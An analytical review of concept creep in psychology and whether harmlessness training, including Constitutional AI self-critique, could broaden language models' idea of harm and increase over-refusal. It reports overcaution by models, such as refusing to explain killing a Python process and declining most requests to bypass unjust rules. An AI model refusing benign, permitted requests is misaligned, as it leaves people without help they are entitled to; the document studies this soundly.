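# Concept creep in human ideas of harm and the broadening of harmlessness in AI models

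## Concept creep, harmlessness training and over-refusal

Concept creep is the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts such as "trauma", "abuse" and "bullying". In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described the trend and distinguished two forms. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, and vertical creep extends it to milder cases of the same kind.

Something similar to concept creep might happen in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to avoid causing harm, and one method has the model criticise its own answers for harm and then rewrite them. After many cycles of this, a model might treat more and more things as harmful and refuse requests it should answer. No known experiment tests this whole hypothesis, and some parts of it could be true while others are false.

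### How bullying widened

Dan Olweus, a Norwegian psychologist who studied aggression among schoolchildren, gave bullying its first systematic definition in the 1970s. According to an article in The Conversation, the behaviour had to be intentional and repetitive, and the perpetrator had to be more powerful than the victim. Under this definition, a single shove or a fight between equals was not bullying, even if it was nasty.

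*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) sorts the later changes in the concept of bullying into horizontal and vertical creep. The concept expanded horizontally to include bullying among adults in workplaces, shunning and other kinds of exclusion, and intimidation online. It expanded vertically to include acts that did not meet Olweus's conditions because they were unintended, happened only once, or targeted someone with at least as much power as the perpetrator.

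A concept can expand to new kinds of case and to milder ones at the same time. If a manager once forgets to invite a colleague to a meeting, calling this bullying extends the concept to adults at work and to an act that was neither intended nor repeated. Haslam (2020) accepts that the two forms of expansion can coincide and that it may be hard to tell which one a particular change belongs to.

Haslam and colleagues describe the consequences of concept creep as mixed. A wider concept can bring neglected suffering into view, but it can also trivialise severe harm or make people over-sensitive to slight harm. One possible cause they list is the decline of violence and adversity in the West, which may have let less severe threats into categories that once held only extreme ones. Laboratory studies of judgement have found a related effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people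 widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. A model that keeps removing the worst content from its own answers also makes clear examples of harm rarer, and this parallel is the main reason the comparison with concept creep is tempting.

### Harmlessness training and self-critique

Harmlessness is the training goal that a model should neither produce harmful content nor help with harmful acts. It can conflict with helpfulness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

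Much of this training uses a preference model. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the preference model learns from many such choices to score any single answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its answers score higher. The chat model therefore learns to give more of the kinds of answers the original judges preferred. Bai and colleagues had seen this go wrong in an earlier assistant, which gave evasive responses that neither engaged with a sensitive subject nor explained why, such as a canned "I can't answer that". They traced this evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded such answers when prompts were harmful, which could happen without anyone's idea of harm broadening.

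Constitutional AI replaces human judgments of harm with the model's own, guided by a short list of written principles that Bai and colleagues call a constitution. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that can do it. The model then receives a pre-written instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, a step called self-critique. It replies that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. It then receives another instruction, to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking.

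The rewritten answer has the same format as the original, so the procedure can run again on its own output. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and then fine-tuned a model on the results. In a second stage, a judge model (any model that labels or scores answers, for training or evaluation) used a principle to compare pairs of answers, and its choices helped train the preference model for reinforcement learning.

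Repeated revision is therefore different from repeated training. The weights stay fixed during the four rewrites, so the same model would behave exactly as before in a fresh conversation. A training round is one full cycle of generating answers, judging them and updating the weights, and only an update can leave a lasting change in the model. Researchers sometimes use the same word for both. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "rounds" for successive corrections within a conversation. In that study, the internal activation of concepts such as toxicity settled down after several corrections, but a single immoral instruction midway through pushed it straight back up. Because the latest instruction can undo the effect so quickly, it is weak evidence about lasting change.

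Self-critique could still feed a long series of training rounds. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's training still has the model critique and revise its own responses. In its announcement of a new constitution the same month, Anthropic wrote that Claude produces responses and rankings of responses that can train future versions of Claude. The announcement does not include a figure for how much of the training data comes from this source. Whether this process could lead to concept creep depends on which model judges the next round. In the 2022 design, the preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so its standard could not drift during that stage. Drift becomes possible when an updated model serves as the critic or judge for its successor.

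### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that the applicable policy or benchmark counts as acceptable. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives an example in which a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, was asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model apologized and said it could not assist with illegal or harmful activities. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for over-refusal, contrasts 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, such as "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". It counts full refusals separately from partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers anyway.

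Several recent papers, including *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), define over-refusal more narrowly, as the rejection of benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. This definition is adequate for most purposes, but it specifies a cause. A refusal caused by a broadened idea of harm would not count as over-refusal, so the definition rules out the comparison with concept creep before any model has been examined.

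### Three claims

A model's working idea of harm is the set of cases that it treats as harmful when it judges or criticises, whatever definition it would recite if asked. With that in hand, the comparison comes apart into three claims:

1. Over training rounds, the model's working idea of harm broadens.
2. It broadens in both directions, horizontally and vertically.
3. This broadening causes over-refusal to grow.

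Testing whether the idea of harm broadens requires a fixed set of cases and a fixed question. In *Harm Inflation*, McGrath and Haslam built such a test for people, using 66 vignettes that show how narrowly or broadly someone understands bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. The equivalent for a model would present the same cases after every training round, under the same written principle, and ask only whether each one is harmful. A rising share of "harmful" verdicts would count in favour of broadening, and a flat or falling share would count against it. But a rising share could also mean that the model had become better at spotting harm that was there all along, and Bai and colleagues found that more capable models identify harms more accurately. The most informative cases are therefore those that independent human raters firmly judge harmless.

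*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training and located the directions in its internal activations that carry moral content. These directions formed during pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and the later stages of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning barely moved them. This is some evidence against a concept of harm that keeps moving, but it is limited because the study followed a single pass through post-training, not a series of self-critique rounds. Even if the axis from harmless to harmful is stable, the point where the model draws the line could shift along it, and vertical creep would be a shift of this kind.

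Testing the claim about two directions requires cases sorted in advance into milder versions of a familiar harm (vertical creep) and equally serious harms of a new kind (horizontal creep). Suppose a model at first objects only to breaking into a neighbour's wifi. If it later objects to using a café's open network without buying a coffee, its concept has crept vertically. If it starts objecting to a network name that mocks the neighbour, the change looks horizontal because the concern is now offence, but the joke is also milder than a break-in. The ambiguity that Haslam found in human concepts would therefore appear in models too, unless the test set matched its cases for severity. Growth in only one of the two groups would refute the claim, even if the overall share of "harmful" verdicts rose. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to this test. XSTest, for example, groups its prompts by how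 they resemble unsafe ones (a homonym, a figure of speech, a fictional setting), which gives no information about severity.

The causal claim is the most demanding because it assumes that over-refusal is growing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the usual reason to expect this growth, which is that stronger safety training, meant to make models reject more toxic prompts, may also make them reject more harmless prompts that look similar. Yet in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. That comparison covers all refusals, not only refusals of acceptable requests, so it does not show whether over-refusal is growing, but it is reason enough not to assume that it is.

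If over-refusal grows because the model's idea of harm has broadened, the newly refused requests should be the ones it newly judges harmful, and training that keeps those judgements from changing should also keep refusals from changing. It would count against this causal claim if refusals rose on requests the model still judges harmless, or if its idea of harm broadened without affecting refusals because it answered with a warning attached.

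### Four ways to get more refusals

The number of refusals alone cannot show which of these is happening, because at least four different changes raise it. Each change produces different evidence.

| What changed | Does the model judge the request harmful? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A broader concept | Yes, where an earlier version did not | The wider verdicts persist when the model only has to judge and has nothing to refuse |
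| Greater caution about an unchanged concept | No more than before | Refusals spread among doubtful requests however the user words them |
| Reaction to surface wording | No | A harmless synonym brings the answer back |
| New rules from the developer | Either | Refusals start with the rule and follow its text |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model's judgement of harm can differ from its decision to refuse. The three small open models it studied represented harmfulness mainly at the last word of the user's request, and refusal a few tokens later, just before the reply. When the models wrongly refused safe XSTest prompts, their internal state at the user's last word resembled, on average, their state for harmless requests. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction made it answer yes when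 asked whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing them along the refusal direction made the model refuse ordinary requests, but it generally still answered no to that question.

A changed judgement of harm can produce refusals. The harmfulness push alone made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, though it had a much weaker effect on the other two models. But most of the over-refusals these models produced without the push did not come from such a judgement. Zhao and colleagues examined old, small models at one point in time, so their result shows how over-refusal can arise without a broader concept of harm but leaves open what many rounds of self-critique would do.

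It also does not separate caution from surface wording, since both predict that a model will refuse some requests it classifies as harmless. Röttger and colleagues favour surface wording. They think models overfit to words like "kill", probably because safety training showed them such words mostly in unsafe contexts. This is convincing for the Python question but less so for some of their other examples. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 answered that it could not give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life", which shows that it had processed the game context. The refusal could be due to the trigger word, to caution, or to horizontal creep, in which the concept of violence has spread to fictional victims.

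Caution is the more likely explanation when a model discusses a case sensibly but still declines to help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule but still declined to help. Neither a reaction to trigger words nor a failure to recognize that reason explains this pattern well.

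Developers can also change how often a model refuses without retraining it. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%. Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the chat model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 73.7% of the apparent over-refusal of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a hard set of benign prompts to such a classifier, which blocked the requests.

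Written policy also changes, and it can become stricter or looser. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* allows for supplementary guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity and medical advice, which could add refusals, but it also rejects a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach to helping. It warns that it is likely to change in important ways. Each policy change alters what counts as over-refusal. If a developer starts forbidding a kind of request that a benchmark still lists as acceptable, the benchmark will record a rise in over-refusal even though the model is behaving as its developer intended.

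## How harm words broadened in histories and text corpora

The comparison between language models and concept creep assumes that human ideas of harm broadened, both to new kinds of cases (horizontal creep) and to milder ones (vertical creep). Psychologists have looked for this broadening by tracing how psychology defined certain words and by running statistics over large collections of text. Their evidence is about people, so it cannot confirm that a model's idea of harm broadens or that this causes over-refusal. It does affect what to expect of a model that resembled people, and it is fairly good for horizontal creep but mixed for vertical creep.

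### Haslam's case histories

Haslam's 2016 article reviews existing literature to compare earlier and later definitions of six concepts from developmental, clinical and social psychology (bullying, abuse, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice). He claimed that psychology's negative concepts had consistently expanded. Because he picked the six as illustrations, they show that the pattern occurs, but not how many harm words follow it or whether neutral words have broadened just as much.

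Early researchers recognised two kinds of abuse, physical and sexual, both of which involve bodily contact. Haslam counts three horizontal extensions since then. Psychologists added emotional abuse, which can consist entirely of words or of coldness. They often studied it in couples, so the concept, which had covered what adults do to children, came to include what adults do to each other. It then expanded to include neglect, where the harm comes from something a person fails to do. When the field's main journal began in 1976, its title, *Child Abuse and Neglect*, listed the two separately, but a 1991 taxonomy of child abuse included physical neglect as a subtype.

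Haslam is more tentative about vertical creep in the concept of abuse. Bodily contact is tangible, but people can honestly disagree about whether a remark was humiliation or teasing. If the judgement depends on how the victim saw it, behaviour that looks innocuous to an outsider can count as abuse. Similarly, he argues that it is harder to say what a parent should have done than what they should not have done, so minor lapses can count as neglect. This argument explains how vague boundaries could let mild cases into the concept, but it doesn't measure how many entered, and many of the new cases are serious. For example, leaving a child without food is no less serious than hitting them.

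Both directions of broadening are easier to see with trauma. According to *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019), psychologists four decades earlier recognised an event as traumatic only if it was life-threatening, outside normal experience and encountered directly. Later definitions added indirect experiences, such as learning of something terrible that happened to someone else (horizontal), and fairly common stressful events (vertical). *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war* (McBain, 2022), a magazine interview with Haslam, traces the horizontal change to 1980, when post-traumatic stress disorder became an official diagnosis. The vertical change relaxed the old condition that the event be "outside the range of usual human experience".

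Changes in the concept of mental disorder are unusually well documented, because American psychiatrists publish their definitions in successive editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Over time they added disorders of sleep, eating and childhood (horizontal creep) and loosened some criteria (vertical creep). Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, give two examples of loosened criteria from the fifth edition, DSM-5. Its editors removed an exemption for bereaved people from the diagnosis of major depression, and for some anxiety disorders they dropped the requirement that patients recognise their anxiety as unreasonable.

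The loosening of psychiatric diagnosis is the one case that researchers have checked on a fixed set of people. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same patients under successive editions of the DSM, from DSM-III in 1980 to DSM-5 in 2013. It found no general tendency for more patients to qualify under later editions, although critics of psychiatry often describe the loosening as general. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some eating and substance use disorders did expand. Rediagnosing the same patients, like showing a model the same cases after every training round, gives stronger evidence than comparing definitions, because a criterion that looks looser on paper may admit hardly anyone new. Haslam and colleagues suggest that the invention of new kinds of disorder may have mattered more than lower thresholds.

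Addiction mainly expanded horizontally. The word once meant physiological dependence on a substance, but psychologists now also use it for compulsive gambling or shopping. Dropping the requirement of bodily dependence might also let in weaker compulsions, though compulsive gambling can be severe enough that a person loses their house.

Prejudice originally meant open hostility towards ethnic or racial groups. Psychologists extended it horizontally to many other groups and to attitudes such as anxiety and condescension, and vertically to covert or unconscious bias. Through both extensions, a manager who is kind to a disabled colleague but speaks to him as if to a child might now count as prejudiced.

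### Proposed causes

According to Haslam, any explanation of concept creep has to account for why negative concepts in particular changed and why they expanded rather than contracted. It also has to cover both directions of creep and apply to concepts as different as addiction and prejudice.

A rising sensitivity to harm would meet all of these conditions. Haslam drew on the sociologist Frank Furedi, who thinks Western culture has become preoccupied with vulnerability and risk, and on the psychologist Steven Pinker's account of the rights movements of the 1960s. As evidence, Haslam and colleagues cite a study of English-language books published between 1900 and 2007, which found that of five families of moral language, only the use of harm words rose steeply from around 1980. This evidence may be somewhat circular. People who apply harm words more widely will probably also use them more often,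 so the frequency of the words is part of what needs explaining.

A decline in violence, the social counterpart of prevalence-induced concept change, explains vertical creep (extending a concept to milder cases) better than horizontal creep (extending it to new kinds of cases). Haslam gives the example of racism, a term psychologists began to apply to subtler forms of bigotry as violent forms became less common. But the decline alone does not explain why the concept of abuse came to include neglect, which is neither new nor a milder form of hitting.

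*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) lists two further causes from the literature. The first is that a new phenomenon sometimes needs a name, as cyberbullying did once children had phones. This is the least controversial source of creep, and it produces only the horizontal kind. The second is that political actors stretch concepts on purpose to make a problem look more serious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such people "opprobrium entrepreneurs", and *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) also lists them among the causes. Advocates can push a concept in either direction, but their work doesn't explain why unrelated concepts grew at around the same time, unless something had made audiences more receptive to all of them.

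More frequent use may also broaden a word's meaning, whatever first made the word popular. Xiao and colleagues analyzed psychology abstracts statistically and report that the rising use of "trauma" appears to have contributed to its broader meaning.

### Measuring breadth

Case histories depend on a reader's choice of definitions, so Haslam and several linguists turned to statistics. They measure horizontal creep by the variety of contexts in which a word appears. If sentences containing "addiction" were all about drugs in the 1980s but some later ones are about phones, the contexts have become less similar, and the word counts as broader.

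Vylomova and colleagues applied this idea to 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals, about 133 million words in all. They first gave each common word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, so that words from similar abstracts had similar vectors. For each decade from the 1980s to the 2010s they drew 50 occurrences of a target word such as "bullying", and they represented each occurrence by the average vector of the words around it. They then compared every pair of occurrences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. Breadth is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

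breadth = average of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over all pairs of occurrences i and j

Fifty occurrences give 1,225 pairs. Vylomova and colleagues reported the average cosine similarity, so a lower number meant a broader word. They repeated the sampling ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

The results only partly supported Haslam. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, but "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. "Trauma" had stayed about as broad as before, even though its frequency had risen more steeply than that of the other four words. A separate analysis of each word's closest associates showed that "addiction" had moved from narcotics towards gaming, the internet and smartphones, and "trauma" from physical injury towards psychological stress. The shift in "trauma" shows that a word's meaning can change without its contexts becoming more varied.

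Later work found a different result for "trauma". In their 2021 review, Haslam and colleagues describe an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 and its extension to general English texts. In the abstracts, all five words became more frequent and some became broader. The review lists "trauma" and "addiction" among the words that broadened in academic writing and, less strikingly, in general American texts. The academic texts were much the same as those in the 2019 study, so whether "trauma" has crept horizontally seems to depend partly on the method of calculation.

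A control word raises a more serious difficulty. In 2024, Baes and colleagues measured the breadth of "mental health" and "mental illness" between 1970 and 2014, using a newer method that turns whole sentences into vectors. They also measured "perception", a neutral word that no theory of harm predicts will broaden. In the psychology abstracts, all three broadened significantly. To three decimal places, the slope for "perception" was the same as that for "mental health" and half that for "mental illness". In a general collection of books, magazines, newspapers and broadcasts, none of the three had a statistically significant linear trend, though a modest trend would have been hard to detect with only five time points.

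Part of the broadening in psychology may therefore have nothing to do with harm. As the discipline grows and its topics multiply, almost any word it uses will appear in more varied sentences. Baes and colleagues recommend subtracting a baseline rate of change, and rerunning the analysis on texts with shuffled dates to see how much apparent change remains once any real trend is removed. Until someone does this for a good number of harm words and neutral words, the corpus evidence supports horizontal creep in several words but doesn't establish that harm words have broadened more than others.

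### Measuring severity

The breadth measure can barely detect vertical creep, as Vylomova and colleagues acknowledged. If people started using "bullying" for much milder behaviour in the same school playgrounds, the word's contexts would look as uniform as before. Baes and other colleagues of Haslam therefore developed a severity index, which tracks the emotional intensity of the words that appear near a given word.

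The index uses existing ratings from 1,827 Americans, who scored 13,915 English words from 1 to 9 for how pleasant and how emotionally arousing each word was. Xiao and colleagues reversed the pleasantness score and added it to the arousal score, so a happy, calm word scores close to 2 and a distressing, agitating one close to 18. They then took every rated word within five words of "anxiety" or "depression" and averaged the scores for each year. If anxiety had come to mean everyday worry, the words near it should have become milder, lowering the average.

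In psychology abstracts, the words around "trauma" became less severe over the five decades from the 1970s, as the theory predicts. But Xiao and colleagues found that the words around "anxiety" and "depression" became more severe from 1970 to 2018, both in the psychology abstracts and in a general collection of more than 500 million words. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in psychology, with a standardised slope of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfectly straight rise. The year alone accounted for 73% of the variation in its severity index. The slope was 0.41 for "depression" in psychology and 0.38 for "anxiety" in general texts.

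The reason is that psychologists had come to write about anxiety in clinical terms. In the psychology abstracts of the 1970s, the word that appeared most often near "anxiety" was "test", followed by "state" and "measure". By the 2010s it was "depression", followed by "disorder" and "symptom". These three later words score between 9.8 and 11.8, compared with an average of 7.9.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people increasingly treat the two concepts as pathological and that the concepts have not become milder, but their data do not rule out vertical creep. Suppose a student is nervous before an exam. One psychologist calls this test anxiety, and a later one calls it a symptom of an anxiety disorder. The case is as mild as before, but the neighbouring words are more severe. If people began describing ordinary worries in medical terms as those worries entered the concept, vertical creep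 would raise the index, and the test would count that rise as evidence against vertical creep.

Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2023), in *Semantic Shifts in Mental Health-Related Concepts*, applied the severity method to a wider sample of terms in academic and general texts from 1970 to 2016. The following year they described the overall findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma as mixed. They also counted how often one of 11 strengthening adjectives, such as "severe", "serious" or "major", came before a term, reasoning that people may specify "serious mental illness" because the plain term has weakened. The use of these adjectives with "mental illness" rose and later declined in psychology abstracts, but showed no clear trend in general texts.

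The two measures can give opposite results for the same phrase. When researchers count adjectives, the "severe" in "severe mental illness" is a sign of vertical creep. But "severe" presumably also raises the emotional intensity score of the words around "mental illness", and a higher score counts against vertical creep. Baes and colleagues found that these words did become more emotionally intense in psychology, and "severe" was among the most frequent of them from the 1990s onwards, so it could explain some of the rise.

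These problems all arise because a word's contexts are only indirect evidence of its meaning. If newspapers that once mentioned measles only in health stories began to mention it in stories about schools and elections, "measles" would become broader by the cosine measure while still naming the same disease. The severity index has a further weakness in general texts, where only about half of the words near "mental health" and "mental illness" had ratings. It also applies one set of ratings to every decade, as if words like "abuse" and "stress" had felt the same to readers in 1970 as to the people who rated them.

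The equivalent mistake with a model would be to infer which cases it considers harmful from how often it writes "harm" in its critiques or how grave its wording is, because a model could learn to use graver wording without changing any of its verdicts.

### Correction or dilution

Even where a concept has clearly broadened, the change may be an improvement. Calling child neglect abuse identifies a problem that needs a remedy, and calling compulsive gambling an addiction has made new kinds of treatment possible. As drawbacks, Haslam and colleagues mention limits on what people may say and a tendency to divide the world into victims and villains. Xiao and colleagues add that people who describe ordinary adversity as trauma may seek treatment they don't need or come to see themselves as permanently damaged.

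Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, thinks the much-debated question of whether broader words make it harder to communicate is mostly a distraction. She defines conceptual inflation as a change in practice in which people use a term to point out a problem in more kinds of cases and others accept this as appropriate. The definition doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, and it doesn't assume that the newly included cases are real problems or that inflation is a habit of the political left. Kitsik observes that conservatives have been happy to widen "censorship" and "cancelling", while progressives who welcome a broad notion of sexual harassment complain that these two words have become too loose.

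Critics of inflating harm words say that a word like "gaslighting" stops being useful once it covers every kind of dishonesty, because there is no other convenient word for the original behaviour. Defenders reply that women struggled to complain about being harassed in the street when "sexual harassment" covered only the workplace. People also disagree about whether broad categories help us understand harm. The philosopher Ishani Maitra worries that they hide moral differences, such as that between a boss who demands sex in return for a promotion and an office where sexual jokes are common. Others think they show what such cases have in common and how they add up.

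Building on work by the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Nat Hansen, Kitsik responds to both sides that language is more flexible than they assume. Speakers can say "slightly racist" or "harassment in the street", or describe what happened without using any label. Inflation therefore neither prevents people from drawing distinctions nor gives them an ability they lacked. But it can change how a community distributes its attention. If a colleague's jokes count as harassment, a complaint about them has a claim on time and money that a complaint about "annoying jokes" does not. Two people could agree on every detail of the jokes and still disagree about whether to call them harassment, because they disagree about whether the problem deserves those resources.

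This seems right about conversation, where a speaker can always add a qualifier. It is less reassuring where a label is used without one, as on a form with a question about whether harassment took place, or when a judge model returns only the verdict "harmful." A person or system acting on that verdict cannot tell a slight harm from a severe one, so a broader category would have practical effects that speakers could avoid by qualifying the word.

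### Whether "safety" has crept in AI research

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, apply Haslam's scheme to how the people who build, study and regulate AI use the word "safety". They argue that its meaning has crept in both of the scheme's directions. Safety is desirable, unlike bullying or trauma, but the scheme still fits because more things count as threats to safety as people demand more of it.

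To show that the concept of safety has grown, Fearnley and Habli start from its definition in safety science, the engineering discipline concerned with accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this definition, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mainly means physical harm, though severe psychological injury also counts. Fearnley and Habli chose this definition because many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems use it, and the field broadly agrees on what "safety" means.

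They identify two horizontal extensions. One is systemic injustice, which includes biased hiring algorithms and propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. The British government's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its concerns, and in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, asked the government for an expansive definition of safety. The other is existential risk, the possibility that a future AI system escapes human control and causes extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

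Fearnley and Habli's vertical examples concern mental and emotional wellbeing. A safety engineer would traditionally have considered trauma but not low mood. AI researchers now study whether chatbots make users anxious or dependent, and some have proposed safety benchmarks with categories for offensive language or emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute this broadening partly to concern for vulnerable users, for whom an effect that is mild in most people can be serious. They do not mean to trivialise these effects by calling them less severe.

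They decline to say whether the expansion is good overall, but they name both benefits and drawbacks. A broader concept encourages developers to consider how different risks interact. It could also improve safety cases, the structured arguments that companies in industries such as nuclear power use to justify calling a system acceptably safe. If "safe" could mean many things, a developer has to state which harms the argument covers. The drawbacks include disputes within the field. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers object to the attention that existential risk receives. An overly broad term also makes it easier for companies to present general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

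The argument depends heavily on the baseline. Fearnley and Habli concede that theirs is only one definition within safety science, and that engineers treated injustice as secondary rather than ignoring it entirely. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they are comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, as well as earlier uses with later ones, so the difference they find may not be a change within either community. Anyone who started from the 2000s writing on superintelligent machines would find existential risk at the centre of AI safety from the beginning, and would count algorithmic bias and emotional wellbeing as the later additions. Existential risk is also an awkward example of a new kind of harm, because human extinction is a very large number of deaths, and death was already on the engineers' list. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also involves the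 loss of human agency and of a worthwhile future, which is true of some scenarios more than others.

Their evidence is a selection of policy documents, research papers and public statements. They did not measure how often people use "safety" in each sense or test any model, so their study has no direct bearing on whether repeated self-critique broadens a model's idea of harm. It does suggest that a model could instead acquire a broad idea of harm from the people who write safety policies and benchmarks. If those people have widened their own concept, a model that follows their policies could refuse more requests from its first training round.

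## Experiments and surveys on people's judgements of harm

Word statistics show only indirectly which cases people include in a concept. Psychologists can test this more directly by showing people individual cases and asking whether each one is, for example, a threat or an instance of bullying. They can also change the mix of cases partway through an experiment to see whether a person's judgements shift, which tests one possible cause of broadening. Surveys compare many people at a single time, so they show who has broad concepts but not whether anyone's concepts have changed. For language models, this evidence can only suggest how an idea of harm might broaden and how to test for that.

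### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments with Harvard students to test whether people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. In the first, 21 students judged 1,000 dots that ranged in colour from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared alone for half a second, and the student pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue end of the spectrum. This share then stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 6% by trial 351 and remained there. The students received no feedback on their answers.

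The students who saw a stable mix judged each shade at the end much as they had at the start. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues report the size of this shift as curves and regression coefficients, not in percentage points. Their regression predicted each answer from the dot's colour, the trial number and the student's group. The key coefficient, which measured how differently the two groups' use of colour changed over time, was 12.5 (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1). The shift is so unlikely to be due to chance, but the coefficient doesn't translate easily into a number of shades.

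Four more experiments with dots tested how robust the effect was. In a study of 39 students, warning the changing group that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the shift. The shift also occurred whether the share of blue dots fell gradually or dropped from 50% to 6% at once. When Levari and colleagues raised the share from 6% to 50%, students narrowed the category, rejecting shades they had earlier accepted as blue.

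In an experiment with 91 students, researchers asked some participants to do their best to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. They gave others the same request and told them that the five most consistent people would each win $10. Compared with the group whose proportion of blue dots stayed stable, the coefficient for the shift in judgements was 22.0 for students who saw blue dots become rare without any such request, 27.8 for those who received the request, and 15.3 for those who could also win money. Asking for consistency therefore did not reduce the shift, while the prize seems to have reduced it without removing it. The prize was small and few could win it, so people with a strong reason to be consistent might do better.

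The last two experiments involved judgements more closely related to harm. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. The faces came from a continuum of 60, made by blending faces that earlier raters had found very threatening with faces they had found harmless. As threatening faces became rare, students more often judged in-between faces to be threatening.

In the other study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. Levari and colleagues had used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that caused itching, tell them it relieved itching, and record how they reacted. Students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start when the share of unethical ones fell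 from a third to about 4%, but not when the mix stayed stable.

The ethics experiment is the most relevant to harm, but it combines a judgement with a decision. A student who thought the itching plant was no worse than before, but had become more cautious about approving proposals, would also have rejected it. A chatbot's refusal is ambiguous in the same way. The experiments with dots and faces avoid this problem because the students only had to classify what they saw.

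The cases in all seven experiments lay on a single scale, from clear non-examples to clear examples, so the experiments could detect vertical creep (towards milder cases) but not horizontal creep (towards new kinds of case). To test for horizontal creep, an experimenter could make threatening faces rare and then check whether people start to see threats in something else, such as the wording of an email.

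### Replications and the effect of feedback

Psychologists who study searches for rare objects had long found the opposite effect. In a simulated baggage check, for example, people missed far more guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when half did. They had become less willing to call a doubtful shape a weapon.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to feedback. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged whether dots were blue or purple in two sessions of 600 trials each. In only one of the sessions, people were told after every answer whether it was correct. In both sessions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People widened the category "blue" when they had no feedback, as the Harvard students had done, but narrowed it when they had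 feedback.

Lyu and colleagues think people try to behave in much the same way throughout a task. People without feedback can monitor only their own answers, so if they notice that they keep answering "not blue", they may start to answer "blue" more readily. People with feedback also learn about their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, more of their mistakes are purple dots they called blue, so they become stricter about what they call blue.

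A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours and mostly confirmed the pattern. But people who did the session with feedback first kept their strict standard in the session without it, and their category did not widen.

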